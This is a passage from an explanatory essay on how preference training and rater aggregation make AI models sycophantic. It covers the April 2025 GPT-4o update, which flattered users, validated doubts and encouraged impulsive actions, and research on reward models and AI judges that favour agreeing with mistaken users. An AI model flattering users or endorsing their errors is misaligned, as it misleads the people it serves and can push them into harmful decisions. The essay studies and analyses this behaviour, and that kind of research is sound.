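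The misconceptions experiment by Sharma and colleagues shows that independent raters don't completely solve the problem. The raters were not the users who had stated the misconceptions, but some still chose the reply that endorsed the misconception. They may have believed it themselves, or the persuasive reply may have convinced them.

A direct test would show strangers prompts and replies that the prompts' authors had already judged. Both groups would judge the same replies, so a weaker preference for agreement among the strangers would support the conjecture. The strangers would need the same instructions as the authors and enough background, since they may otherwise misjudge a reply that depends on something only the author knows.

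Community Alignment could provide an easier test, because researchers wrote the first prompt in some conversations and raters wrote it in others. The test would check whether the same raters favor agreement more when they wrote the first prompt themselves. People probably choose different subjects when they write their own prompts, so the comparison would need to match prompts by subject and by the validity of the claim.

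### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Thumbs-up clicks are author-coupled, because the person who clicks is judging a reply to their own message. In April 2025, OpenAI gave these clicks a larger role in training and soon had to withdraw the resulting model.

OpenAI combined several changes to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, into one update. The changes included better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

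The combined model did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test. In the A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but they had not specifically reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of its release tests measured it. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the favorable results and chose to launch.

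OpenAI began releasing the model on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call".

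OpenAI says the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favor more agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It also acknowledged that one default personality could not suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, and promised more choice of personality.

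The episode shows that a model can get good average ratings and still be seriously sycophantic. Many users can also be unhappy even when the average is good. If 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users had disliked the update, that would have been 50 million people, and the A/B test could still have favored it. Users who liked a reply when they rated it may also have changed their minds later, after they acted on the advice or noticed that the model praised everything.

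The episode doesn't show that most users prefer sycophancy. OpenAI's accounts include no figures for the A/B test or the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how large the preference was or how it varied between users. People may have liked the new version for its fresher information or better memory. The public complaints are no better a measure of opinion, because annoyed people have more reason to post.

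The effect of pooling, or even of the thumbs signal, also can't be isolated from this episode. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said each change may have contributed. To separate their effects, the company would have to train versions of the model that each leave out one change, then measure how sycophantic each version is. It had already tested the changes individually, but not for sycophancy.

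## How training enlarges a small lean toward agreement

Even a mild taste for flattery among users can lead to the kind of amplification that OpenAI suspected in GPT-4o. Shapira and colleagues worked out when training turns a slight difference in scores into a large difference in behavior, and when it pushes the other way.

### From a narrow lead to a habit

Training seeks a high average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If it fully succeeds, the trained model's probability of giving each reply is

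new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × r)

Here r is the reply's score, β is the optimization pressure, and ∝ means the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The pressure β equals 1/τ, where τ is the penalty weight from the first section, so a weak penalty means strong pressure.

In the 70–30 population from the loan example, the affirming reply won 51.7% of comparisons with the tactful correction, which gives it a lead of 0.0686 in the reward model. Suppose the starting model gives each reply half the time. After training, the affirming reply's share is

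1 / (1 + exp(−0.0686 × β))

When one reply was more validating than the other, raters in HH and Chatbot Arena chose it 59% of the time, a lead of about 0.36. The table also shows what happens to a reply with that lead.

| Optimization pressure (β) | Share after training, if the reply won 51.7% | Share after training, if the reply won 59% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.7% | 59.0% |
| 5 | 58.5% | 86.1% |
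| 10 | 66.5% | 97.4% |
| 30 | 88.7% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1, the assistant's replies match the raters' split. As β increases, the replies become more one-sided than the raters were. At β = 30, a borrower who wanted the correction would get it about one time in nine, although the correction won nearly half of the raters' comparisons.

If the correction had won 51.7% of comparisons, training would have made corrections more common by the same amount, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on which answer is flattering.

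A small scoring advantage for agreement can still shape the assistant even if clarity, detail and length affect the score far more. If those qualities are equally common among affirming and correcting replies, they favor neither kind on average. The trained assistant will then write more clearly and also agree more.

It is harder to say how much pressure is realistic. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used a penalty weight of 0.02 in one experiment, which corresponds to β = 50. They also point out that multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as making β ten times larger, so β means little without the scale of the scores. The formula also describes an ideal end point that real training only approximates.

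Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model but doesn't avoid the problem, because it optimizes toward the same end point. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that when tastes differ, the method also favors replies in the order of their Borda counts.

In the 70–30 population, training enlarges the agreeable answer's lead even though the other answer has higher average utility. Repeated labels from each person could correct the ranking. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) shows that the number of repeats needed grows only slowly as the difference in utility shrinks. But platforms rarely collect repeats. Chatbot Arena's January 2024 data had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and those were not repeats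 of the same comparison.

### When agreement rises and when it falls

A real assistant can write countless replies to one prompt, some agreeing with the user and some not. Shapira and colleagues measure sycophancy as the share of agreeing replies on prompts where the user is wrong. For any one prompt, their first theorem gives the change:

change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z

A is 1 if a reply agrees and 0 if it corrects. Each reply has weight exp(βr), and Z is the average weight. Cov is the covariance across the starting model's replies. It is positive, and agreement therefore rises, exactly when agreeing replies have a higher average weight than correcting ones.

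The same change can be written as

p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of replies that agreed before training, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting replies. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model is evenly split and close to zero when it nearly always does the same thing. A model that reliably corrects a mistake before this stage gives training very few agreeing replies to amplify.

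Under weak training pressure, only the average scores matter. Agreement then rises if agreeing replies score higher on average than corrections do. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these two averages the mean reward gap.

Under strong pressure, a few exceptional replies can matter more than the average. Suppose every affirming reply to the loan prompt scores 1. Nine in ten corrections score 0, but the tenth works out the monthly payments and scores 3. Corrections average only 0.3, so weak pressure favors affirmation. If half the replies affirm at the start, that share rises to 55% at β = 0.5 but falls to 15% by β = 2, because the exponential gives so much weight to the corrections that score 3.

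Strong training pressure can also make the assistant more sycophantic even when corrections score higher on average. This can happen if the reward model gives a very high score to one rare kind of flattery. A developer who checks only the average would miss it.

### Choosing the best of several replies

Developers can also use a reward model without changing the assistant. In best-of-N selection, the assistant writes N replies and the user gets the one with the highest score. A larger N means more optimization pressure. The change in agreement is

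N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's replies that score no higher than this one.

U depends on a reply's rank, so the size of a lead doesn't matter. Suppose the assistant writes only our affirming reply and our tactful correction, half the time each, and the affirming reply always scores slightly higher. The user gets the correction only if all N replies are corrections. So the user gets the affirming reply 75% of the time with two replies and about 94% of the time with four, whether its lead is 0.0686 or 3. In practice, the scores of agreeing and correcting replies overlap, so a small lead has a smaller effect than in this example.

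### Why mixed tastes strain the theory

To trace the mean reward gap back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one reply agrees and the other corrects. Their mixed-pair bias statistic is

B = average of ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is now the chance that the agreeing reply wins. These are the average log-odds from the previous section, and they equal the mean reward gap if the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

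But Shirali and colleagues prove that a single Bradley–Terry model generally can't represent the pooled preferences of people with different tastes, even when each person's own preferences follow such a model.

The loan example shows why if we add a lavish reply that calls the plan brilliant. The mild majority likes it 1 point more than the affirming reply, and the strong minority likes it 4 points less. The lavish reply then beats the affirming reply in 51.7% of comparisons, the same rate at which the affirming reply beats the correction. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these two leads add up, so the lavish reply should beat the correction 53.4% of the time, but it actually wins 61.7%. This is because the majority prefers the lavish reply to the correction more firmly than it preferred the affirming reply, while the minority already chose the correction almost every time, so its stronger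 dislike of the lavish reply barely changes its choices.

With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores place the three replies 0.18 apart, and every predicted win rate is off by about 2.8 percentage points. For cases like this, Shapira and colleagues prove a weaker result:

mean reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the average error in the predicted win rates for mixed pairs. All real and predicted win rates for those pairs must lie between δ and 1 − δ.

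With the lavish reply included, B is 0.27 and the error term is 0.12, so the theorem guarantees a gap of at least 0.15 in favor of agreement. The fitted gap is about 0.27. But the same error would be larger than a B of 0.0686. To guarantee a gap in favor of agreement when B is that small, the average error would have to be under 1.7 percentage points even in the most favorable case.

If the fit is poor, the direction can be wrong. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four replies in which B is +0.316, but the fitted scores favor correction by 0.066.

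The scores can also depend on which replies the developer sampled, as the earlier example with blunt replies showed. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) includes a proof that the scores always depend on the sampling when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. The safest course is to measure the gap in the finished reward model instead of inferring it from the labels.

### What the reward models favored

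Shapira and colleagues applied that direct approach to three open reward models trained on human comparisons. In some prompts, the user asked a factual question and tentatively suggested an answer. For example, one user asked whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and added, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenged the assistant's first answer and asked whether it was sure.

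For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. The reward models then scored all 128. Corrective replies had the higher average score on most prompts, but agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of them, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer.

This would be a serious fault, even though it is much narrower than a general preference for flattery, because the accurate reply should score higher on nearly every factual question. The three reward models had similar rates, although the largest was more than ten times the size of the smallest. All three are small by commercial standards, so a company's own reward model may give good corrections the higher score more often.

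The test can't fully separate agreement from style. Instructions to support the user may also produce more encouraging or confident replies, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. A few prompts had no real mistake to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the assistant's favorite color and suggests blue.

They next tested whether the gap predicts behavior. They divided the prompts by which kind of reply had scored higher, then had another model write N new replies to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest (best-of-N selection). As N grew, the selected replies became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the rest. This supports the theory, but the result is not very surprising, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the replies.

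Shapira and colleagues also compared two existing open models, one before and one after reinforcement learning. The later model was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. They did not train the later model on the scores they measured, so this comparison can't show that those gaps caused the increase.

Training can increase agreement overall even when correction scores higher on most prompts. Suppose agreement rises by 20 percentage points on 35% of prompts and falls by only 5 points on the other 65%, because the model already corrected most mistakes there. Agreement would then rise by nearly 4 points overall.

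### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If the lean comes from the score, a developer can correct the score. Shapira and colleagues propose a limit: on prompts where the user is wrong, training must not make the assistant agree more often than the starting model did. Among all the models that respect this limit, they find the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. Training reaches it with the score

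r − λ × A

on those prompts, and the ordinary score everywhere else. The penalty for each prompt is

λ = the larger of 0 and ln(m₁ / m₀) / β

In the two-reply loan example, the penalty λ is 0.0686 at any level of pressure, which exactly cancels the affirming reply's lead and leaves its share at 50%. If corrections already have the larger average weight, the penalty is zero.

The penalty stops training from adding sycophancy but does not remove what was there before. It therefore helps less with models like the small open ones Yang and colleagues tested, which were nearly as sycophantic before preference training as after it. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt also takes a lot of computation. Shapira and colleagues suggest using one penalty for all prompts, but this would control only average agreement, so agreement could still rise on some prompts if it fell on others.

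In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a simple classifier to recognize sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity, then subtracted the classifier's output from the reward model's score. They asked an assistant for feedback on 300 poems, with the user claiming to like or dislike each one, and used best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N replies, with N up to 32. As N grew, the feedback followed the user's opinion more closely under the ordinary score and less closely under the penalized score.

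Any such penalty depends on reliably detecting agreement. Under the proposal by Shapira and colleagues, the developer must also know when the user is wrong. Otherwise the penalty would discourage the assistant from confirming correct statements, such as that 18 − 12 is 6. Shapira and colleagues note that soft endorsement can be hard to tell from neutrality, especially when a reply conveys it through selective framing.

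AI graders still disagree about which replies agree with the user inappropriately. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had three of them judge the same 28,402 replies, any two gave the same verdict 71% to 78% of the time. One flagged 42.1% of the replies and another only 30.6%. Strong optimization makes grading errors worse, because the assistant is rewarded for finding replies that validate the user in ways the grader misses. For example, it might call the science on vaccines and autism "still debated".

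Even an accurate penalty may move the problem elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small model with a penalty on long replies. Its replies got shorter, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. The researchers did not test a penalty on agreement, but an assistant that can no longer raise its score by endorsing the loan plan might raise it by praising the borrower's diligence instead.

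A developer who only rescores old replies may miss such a shift, since the trained assistant writes new ones. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing the replies it produces after training and tracking several traits at once. None of the 30 published works they surveyed gave enough evidence to show that a correction had removed a bias without moving it or doing other damage.

### Whether AI judges avoid the problem

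Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as supporting the replacement of human raters with written rules or AI supervision. An AI judge with fixed grading instructions has no stake in the loan plan and doesn't necessarily share the borrower's mistakes, but someone still has to decide what those instructions reward.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how that choice affects sycophancy. They started with 3,602 labels for values that AI models express in real conversations, such as empathy and courtesy, and picked 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophancy. Another AI model wrote a rubric for each value without being told about sycophancy. Some of the rubrics still included instructions to reward it. The social harmony rubric, for example, instructed the judge to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

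Each value also had an opposite rubric, which for social harmony rewarded willingness to disagree and correct. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, with each of the 40 rubrics, and one more with a neutral rubric. In every run, the same AI judge scored the model's replies from 1 to 5. After 1,000 training steps, a separate AI grader checked each copy on 3,328 test messages.

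| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasized the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Emphasized the opposite | 36.93% |

For all 20 values, the rubric that emphasized the value produced more inappropriate agreement than the opposite rubric did. The average gap grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250 and 2.95 after 1,000, as one would expect if training amplified a lean in the scores. The largest gap, for supportiveness, was 5.98 points.

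Compared with the neutral rubric, the values themselves raised inappropriate agreement by only 2 points on average. The rest of the gap came from the opposite rubrics, many of which explicitly required corrections. Some went further, such as the opposite of courtesy, which rewarded "blunt honesty" even if it made the user uncomfortable. A lower rate of inappropriate agreement under such a rubric doesn't mean the replies were better, because the measure doesn't count unjustified criticism.

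When Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 values drawn at random, some rubrics increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Rubrics that emphasized "clinical precision" or "realistic expectations," for example, produced less of it than rubrics that emphasized the opposite. The experiment used only one small model and one training method, so it shows that an AI judge can teach sycophancy by accident, but not how often that happens in commercial training.

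No copy of the model learned from human raters, so the results can't show whether an AI judge would do better or worse than people. A judge with a single rubric removes the disagreement between raters, but only by applying one taste to everyone. If the rubric rewards supportiveness, the preference of the borrower who wanted a warning has no influence on training.

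## Whether a different voting rule would reward less flattery

Developers who keep human raters could still combine their labels with a different voting rule, which can change the winner. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank options A, B and C. Borda's rule picks C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first-place votes, picks A. Ranked pairs, which follows the majority vote between each pair of options and ignores the narrowest majority if the results form a cycle, picks B.

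Researchers have proposed several replacements for the Borda count in RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says these make the choice of rule more explicit but cautions that some are not yet settled practice. The replacements also give different results in the loan example, where 70% of raters prefer the affirming reply by 1 unit of utility and 30% prefer the tactful correction by 4.

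### Rules that follow the majority

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) recommends a rule called maximal lotteries, which assigns each reply a probability of being given. The probabilities are defined by a game in which two players each pick a reply, and the player whose reply more raters prefer wins points equal to the margin. If a player picks replies with the probabilities in a maximal lottery, no opponent can beat that player on average.

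If one reply beats every other in a majority vote, the maximal lottery always gives that reply. If the majorities form a cycle, it picks a reply at random, with chances that depend on the votes. In the earlier cycle among the three loan replies, each has a one-third chance.

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to training. It looks for an assistant whose replies win at least half of their comparisons with any rival assistant's replies, and it doesn't need a single score for each reply. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning approximates maximal lotteries.

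Neither method helps the borrower who wanted a warning. The affirming reply wins 51.7% of comparisons with the correction, so a maximal lottery always selects it. RLHF does the same if developers remove the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

With three replies, majority rule can even produce more flattery than RLHF. In the earlier case, 55% of raters like the affirming reply best, and the other 45% put the tactful correction first and the affirming reply last. Borda's rule picks the tactful correction, because everyone prefers it to the blunt one. But the affirming reply beats each correction by 55% to 45%, so a maximal lottery picks it every time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue against Borda's rule using the same pattern with colors, where three of five people like blue best but red wins on points. Their objection is reasonable if the aim is to respect the majority, but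 in the loan case it favors the more flattering reply.

Halpern and colleagues report that the developers of many prominent systems already reduce the raters' split on each pair of replies to the majority's choice before they fit the reward model. The reward model then ranks replies by how many others they beat in a majority vote, which is known as Copeland's rule. In the same three-reply case, the affirming reply beats two others, the tactful correction beats one and the blunt correction beats none. Using only the majority's choice, which is meant to remove noise, would therefore change the winner from the correction to the affirming reply.

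Near-copies of a reply don't affect the result under maximal lotteries, as they can under Borda's rule. This advantage protects the correction only where a majority prefers it.

### How much average utility a rule can lose

Majority rules ignore how much people care. By average utility, the correction should win. If each rater's less-liked reply counts as zero, the affirming reply averages 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and the correction averages 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The best reply is then 1.2 / 0.7 = 1.71 times as good as the one that a majority rule delivers. Distortion is the highest value this ratio can reach in any population:

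distortion = worst case of (best achievable average utility / average utility the method delivers)

A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 2 means people might get only half the average utility they could have had.

Gölz and colleagues calculated distortion for RLHF and Nash learning. They put all utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, then multiplied the difference between two utilities by a number before applying each rater's personal Bradley–Terry formula. The number measures how reliably raters pick the reply they value more. They call it β, but this section calls it k because the previous section used β for optimization pressure. In the loan example, k is 4 because the largest utility difference, 4, shrinks to 1 on their scale.

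For Nash learning, the distortion is

(k / 2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

At k = 4 this comes to 2.07, so Nash learning always delivers at least 48% of the best achievable average utility. No method can guarantee more if each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible replies. Gölz and colleagues prove an upper limit of 4.30, the square of 2.07, on the distortion of RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. When k is large, RLHF's distortion is at least about k, roughly twice that of Nash learning.

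Those are worst cases. With only the two loan replies to choose from, both methods always pick the affirming one and lose the same amount, so the better guarantee makes no difference to the borrower.

The gap can grow much larger when a penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting behavior. Gölz and colleagues show this with an example of three replies, adapted here to the loan. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve a very popular reply that the starting model almost never writes. For 92% of raters, that reply is worth 4, a tactful correction is worth 1, and lavish praise is worth 0. For the other 8%, lavish praise is worth 4 and the other two replies are worth 0.

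Lavish praise then beats the popular reply about 9.5% of the time, thanks to its few fans, and the correction beats it about 8.4% of the time. If raters hardly ever compare the praise with the correction directly, the reward model scores the praise higher. The penalty prevents training from making the popular reply common, so the assistant has to choose between the other two and learns to praise. Its average utility is 0.32, when the correction would have given 0.92. (If the 8% loved blunt criticism instead, the assistant would learn to be blunt.)

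In examples like this, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with k, and it has no upper limit if developers' choices of the two replies in a pair are correlated. Nash learning keeps its original guarantee in both situations.

Later work is more favorable to RLHF. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, studied a version that caps the reward model's scores before training. According to Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, this version's distortion grows only in proportion to k if both replies in every comparison come independently from the starting model. Nash learning's distortion grows at the same rate. Developers may therefore get much of the benefit of a different voting rule by controlling which replies raters compare.

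### Guarantees for groups

A result can be good on average and still give a minority nothing it wants. Brodkey and colleagues extend Nash learning's guarantee to every group on a list the developer makes in advance, even if the groups overlap. Their method keeps a separate lottery for each group, and a user who belongs to several groups gets a weighted mix of those groups' lotteries. Each new comparison updates every group the rater belongs to, so the method needs only one comparison per person.

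They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups based on traits such as age and coffee expertise. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning, which learns from everyone's pooled choices. Picking a coffee at random scored 1.12, so it served the worst-off group better than Nash learning did. A second test used AI-generated ratings of six answers to why the sky is blue. Random choice did much worse there, partly because two of the answers were wrong. It scored 1.74, compared with 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.07 for the new method.

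If a developer knew which users wanted criticism, everyone in the loan example could get the reply they prefer. Average utility would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9, compared with 1.2 for the best single reply. But a developer who sorts users into groups needs groups that predict taste. Age, gender and personality have not reliably predicted taste for pushback, although the tests were imprecise. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if the developer's information about users is unrelated to their preferences, no method can guarantee more than Nash learning does. Grouping users by whether they have asked for criticism would probably work better than grouping them by age.

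### Protecting whoever is worst off

The goal of a max-min rule is to make the worst-off group's result as good as possible. Gölz and colleagues describe methods that sort raters into clusters by their preferences, fit a reward model to each cluster, and train the assistant to raise the lowest of the clusters' rewards.

Suppose the assistant affirms with probability p, and each rater's less-liked reply is worth zero. The mild majority gets an average utility of p, and the strong minority gets 4 × (1 − p). The lower of the two is as high as possible when they are equal:

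p = 4 × (1 − p), so p = 0.8

The assistant therefore affirms 80% of the time. The minority gets few corrections because it values them so much that correcting one time in five is enough to raise its average to the majority's.

We could instead measure regret, which is how far the assistant's replies fall short of what each person wanted. If the assistant affirms with probability p, the majority's regret is 1 − p and the minority's is 4p. The larger of the two is smallest when p = 0.2, so minimizing it would make the assistant affirm only 20% of the time.

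Both calculations use the same raters and preferences. They differ only in whether a rater's worse or better reply has a utility of zero. Preference labels can't determine which reply should have zero utility, because adding the same amount to both utilities doesn't change any of the rater's choices.

The table also compares people by rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, which *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* discusses as a possible assumption.

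| How to compare raters | Reply with the highest average utility | Share of affirming replies under max-min |
|---|---|---|
| Less-liked reply counts as 0 | Correction | 80% |
| Preferred reply counts as 0 (regret) | Correction | 20% |
| Everyone's scale runs from 0 to 1 | Affirming | 50% |

On the 0-to-1 scale, the minority's strong feelings no longer count for more, so average utility favors the affirming reply by 0.7 to 0.3. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) uses such scales to study elections and RLHF, not to decide how much an assistant should flatter. But someone who thinks each person's satisfaction should carry equal weight has a reason to use one for that purpose.

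The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for adding up utilities. His 1955 theorem, as *The Sign Estimator* (2025) summarizes it, assumes that individuals and society both follow the standard rules for choosing between gambles, that society treats people alike, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society's utility has to be the sum of individual utilities. This is an argument for sums over max-min rules, but a developer would still need a way to measure two people's utilities in the same units.

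Gölz et al. and Brodkey et al. get their common unit by assuming that k is the same for everyone. In effect, they assume that people who choose more consistently care more. But some people are more decisive without caring more. If the 30% who almost always pick the correction don't care more than the majority, the correction no longer has the higher average utility.

### Giving each taste its share

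Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object to methods that make an assistant always give the reply a narrow majority prefers. If support for a reply rises from just under 50% to just over it, an assistant trained with Nash learning, or with RLHF without a penalty, goes from never giving that reply to always giving it. Kim and colleagues want the assistant to give each reply at a rate close to the share of raters who like it best.

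Comparisons don't directly reveal how many people like a reply best, but they set an upper limit. If a reply loses to some rival 60% of the time, at most 40% of raters can have it as their favorite. The method therefore finds each reply's lowest win rate, L, and sets

probability of a = L(a) / (sum of L over all replies)

In the two-reply loan example, the assistant affirms 51.7% of the time and corrects 48.3% of the time, although only 30% of raters prefer the correction. If raters always chose the reply they like better, as Kim and colleagues assume, the split would be 70–30. Here the majority has only a mild preference, so its members sometimes choose the correction, and those votes count as support for it.

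With three replies, the combined share for corrections can depend on which tone the raters who want correction prefer. Suppose again that 55% of raters like the affirming reply best. If the other 45% put the tactful correction first, the lowest win rates are 55% for affirming, 45% for tactful and 0% for blunt, so the shares match people's first choices. If they put the blunt correction first, the lowest win rates are 55%, 45% and 45%. These add up to 145%, so the affirming reply's share falls to 38% and each correction gets 31%, even though 55% of raters still like the affirming reply best. This happens because the comparisons can't show which correction the other raters like best, so the method allows for both possibilities.

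Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee every group a share and also always pick a reply that beats all others by majority vote. Their method therefore includes a setting that moves gradually from one aim to the other. They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. Movies recommended by RLHF beat a random one about 78% of the time, and those recommended by Nash learning did so about 77% of the time, but both methods gave some groups' favorites no chance of being recommended. At its most proportional setting, the new method's recommendations beat a random movie only 60% of the time, but even the worst-represented favorite got about half of its fair share.

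Giving a group its fair share of replies doesn't mean that each member gets the reply they prefer. If 70% of borrowers prefer affirmation and 30% prefer correction, an assistant that affirmed 70% at random and corrected the rest would give only 58% of them the reply they prefer (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Always affirming would satisfy 70%.

### Scores that allow for disagreement

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues used to detect hidden context, can also help to choose a reply. Because it gives each reply a range of possible scores, a developer can rank replies by the low end of the range instead of the middle. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A harmful answer may look good to raters who judge helpfulness and terrible to raters who judge harmlessness. Ranking by the low end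 made the reward models much less likely to prefer such answers.

Suppose the method had learned the loan raters' true utilities, with each person's two utilities centered on zero. The affirming reply would be worth 0.5 to 70% of raters and −2 to the other 30%. The correction would be worth −0.5 to the 70% and 2 to the 30%. A developer who ranked each reply by its score among the tenth of raters least satisfied with it would choose the correction, because −0.5 is higher than −2. If the raters with strong feelings wanted validation instead, a developer using the same rule would choose the affirming reply.

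The method also requires detecting that raters differ this much, which is impossible with only one anonymous label from each rater. Caution can also favor the friendly answer that leaves out the repayment problem, as Borda's rule can.

### When most raters want validation

A voting rule that follows raters' choices will reward validation if most of them prefer it, as a small majority did in the three-assistant experiment. The correction had higher average utility only because the minority who preferred it cared more.

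None of these rules takes into account whether the loan is a good idea. A developer who tries them all and keeps the one that produces the most corrections has already decided that corrections are better, and could train for them directly. There may be other good reasons to change the rule, such as protecting minorities or reducing the effect of duplicate replies. Reducing flattery is a weak reason, because the same change could increase flattery for another population.

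A more promising reply is that the votes are poor evidence of what people want. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, suggest modeling a rater's choices as a biased version of the rater's true utility, in which some features of a reply count for too much. Suppose a warning about the loan is worth 3 to a rater and encouragement is worth 2. If the rater counts encouragement double when choosing, the affirming reply scores 4 and wins. If every rater had this bias, the labels would unanimously favor the affirming reply, and no sensible voting rule could choose the warning, even though every rater would be better off with it.

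In ordinary RLHF, a rater has to guess how advice will turn out. One remedy, tested in *RLHS* (2025), is to have an AI model simulate what happens next and base the feedback on that outcome. In the paper's experiments, this served users' underlying interests better than AI feedback without hindsight. In the loan example, the judgment would come after the simulated payments had fallen due.

Ratings made in hindsight can also mislead. A simulation may be wrong about cryptocurrency, and a real borrower may get lucky. If the coins rose for 60% of borrowers, most would approve of the affirming reply in hindsight, even if the other 40% lost far more than the winners gained. A developer would need to measure the size of the gains and losses as well as count satisfied customers. Reflection also may not undo the effect of flattery. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, affirmation made people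 surer that they were in the right, and someone who still feels that way a month later may approve of the reply.

Developers could also ask raters to judge facts instead of choosing the response they prefer. Conitzer and colleagues point to research on voting as a way to settle questions of fact. If 11 independent raters each have a 60% chance of judging correctly whether the borrower could make the payments, their majority will be right about 75% of the time. The assistant could then learn to warn people who couldn't make the payments, whether or not raters like reading warnings. This works only where raters are right more often than wrong. Where a misconception is common enough that raters are usually wrong, a majority vote would be wrong even more often than a single rater.

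Written principles move the decision further from individual replies. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a push to replace RLHF with approaches such as Constitutional AI, in which an AI model evaluates replies against a list of principles. Conitzer and colleagues explain that the model is given a prompt, some principles and two replies, and its probability of choosing each reply becomes training data for the reward model.

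People who favor flattery when they vote on replies may well choose differently when they vote on principles. Truthfulness came first in Coelho and Hale's survey, so a vote on principles could favor correction.

But people also disagree about principles, and Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution has to combine their views too. Someone then has to decide what happens when two principles conflict. Even if large majorities voted for both "Tell users the truth" and "respect users' right to take risks", that wouldn't settle how hard the assistant should press a borrower who has heard the warning once and wants to go ahead.

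## Fitting the model to each user

A different voting rule or a written list of principles still produces one assistant for everyone. Personalization lets the assistant respond differently to each user. If it knew which borrowers wanted a warning about the loan, it could warn them and affirm the rest. But an assistant that knows who enjoys validation can also flatter those people more reliably than one trained on a single pooled score.

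### The case against an average user

Gârbacea argues that no way of merging conflicting preferences is neutral, drawing on a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Arrow set four reasonable conditions for a voting rule with three or more options. The group's ranking should be consistent, no single voter should dictate it, an option that everyone prefers to another should rank above it, and the order of two options should not depend on a third. No rule can always meet all four. Borda's rule fails the last one, which is why adding a blunt correction could change whether the affirming reply or the tactful correction came first. Gârbacea treats the theorem as an analogy, because Arrow studied rankings and a reward model produces numerical scores.

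The other part of the case concerns people whose tastes are far from the majority's. In Gârbacea's example, 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like caveats, so training makes the assistant direct with everyone. When people differ on several things, more of them get an assistant that doesn't fully suit them. Suppose users split 60–40 on directness, on length and on formality, and the three tastes are unrelated. An assistant built from the majority's choices would then completely suit only about 22% of users (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

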